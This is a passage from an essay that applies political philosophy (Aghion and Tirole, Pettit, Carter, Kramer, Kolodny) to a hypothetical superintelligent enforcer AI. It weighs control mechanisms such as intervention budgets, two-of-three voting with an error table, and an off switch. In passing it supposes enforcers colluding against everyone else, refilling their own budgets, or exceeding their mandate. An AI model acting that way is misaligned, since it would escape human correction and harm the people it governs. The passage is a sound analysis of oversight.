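Another possibility is to make intervention expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who can stop a project after it has started but lose a lot by doing so, so they do it only when the stakes are high. An enforcer could be required to use a fixed budget to compensate everyone it stopped. If the budget were too small to cover many mistakes, the enforcer would have to save its interventions for serious threats. This would work only if it could not refill the budget itself.

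Dividing the power might be more promising. Suppose three enforcers each recognize 99 percent of real threats and wrongly react to 1 percent of the harmless acts they notice, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree before anyone intervenes | Real threats missed | Harmless acts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer acting alone | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Two out of three | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
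| All three | About 3 percent | 0.0001 percent |

Requiring two of three votes reduces both kinds of error. But enforcers built by the same company from similar data would probably make the same mistakes, and three superintelligences might cooperate against everyone else. Each would also need enough strength to stop the others from acting alone, which could lead to a conflict far more destructive than a wrongful intervention.

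People could instead keep a switch that turns the enforcer off. Somebody could then resist it, which would give people some of the leverage that European industries and French legislators had. But anyone planning a forbidden act would have a reason to seize the switch, and if a small council controlled it, everyone else would have to worry about what the council wanted.

### Power that nobody uses

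Even if all this works and the enforcer never goes beyond its mandate in a thousand years, Philip Pettit's theory would imply that the people under it were not fully free. In the republican tradition that Pettit (2026) defends in *Domination and Subordination*, people are free when the law protects their ability to make a standard range of choices as they wish, whatever others want them to do. A slave with a kind master lacks this protection and is unfree however much latitude the master allows. Pettit has worked on versions of the idea since 1990 and named it freedom as non-domination in 1997.

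Pettit explains the domination of a person by starting with domination in a particular choice. Suppose a town can ban casinos, permit them, or permit and tax them. It has all three options only because the enforcer does not care which it chooses. If the enforcer came to dislike casinos, the town could not stop it from closing them.

One reply comes from philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference. They can agree that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped obeying. Carter and Kramer would see no loss of freedom in the town's choice about casinos if the enforcer would leave the town alone whatever it decided and however rudely people spoke about the enforcer. On this view, the Finns were unfree to the extent that they had to please Moscow to be left alone.

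Pettit's supporters want more than a low chance of interference. A master may be unlikely to interfere just because he is good-natured, and the slave has no control over that. But *Preserving Republican Freedom* accepts that no safeguard can rule out interference altogether, and asks instead for protections that make noninterference as probable as possible, even when the stronger party has the power to interfere.

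It is unclear whether an enforcer's built-in limits would count as such a protection. They would be part of the enforcer, like a master's good nature, but people would have put them there, as citizens put limits into a constitution. The comparison with a constitution is most convincing if people can inspect the limits and change them later. If nobody could correct the limits after the builders set them, later generations would depend on the builders' skill and good intentions.

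Defenders of an enforcer can also argue that people could be dominated without one. If a few individuals could each build a weapon that killed millions, everyone else would depend on those individuals' restraint. An enforcer that removed this threat would replace many relationships of domination with one very large one. Pettit's theory treats freedom as a matter of degree, so it does not automatically favor either world. A state that citizens control would be better than both, provided it was strong enough to stop anyone from building the weapons.

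Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in *Domination and Subordination*, questions whether non-domination should be so central to what the state owes its citizens. He thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. People might not feel inferior to a machine that claimed no rank and treated everyone alike, any more than they feel inferior to the weather. They would have a stronger complaint if the leaders of a company or government could redirect the machine, because those leaders would stand above everyone else even if they never used that power.
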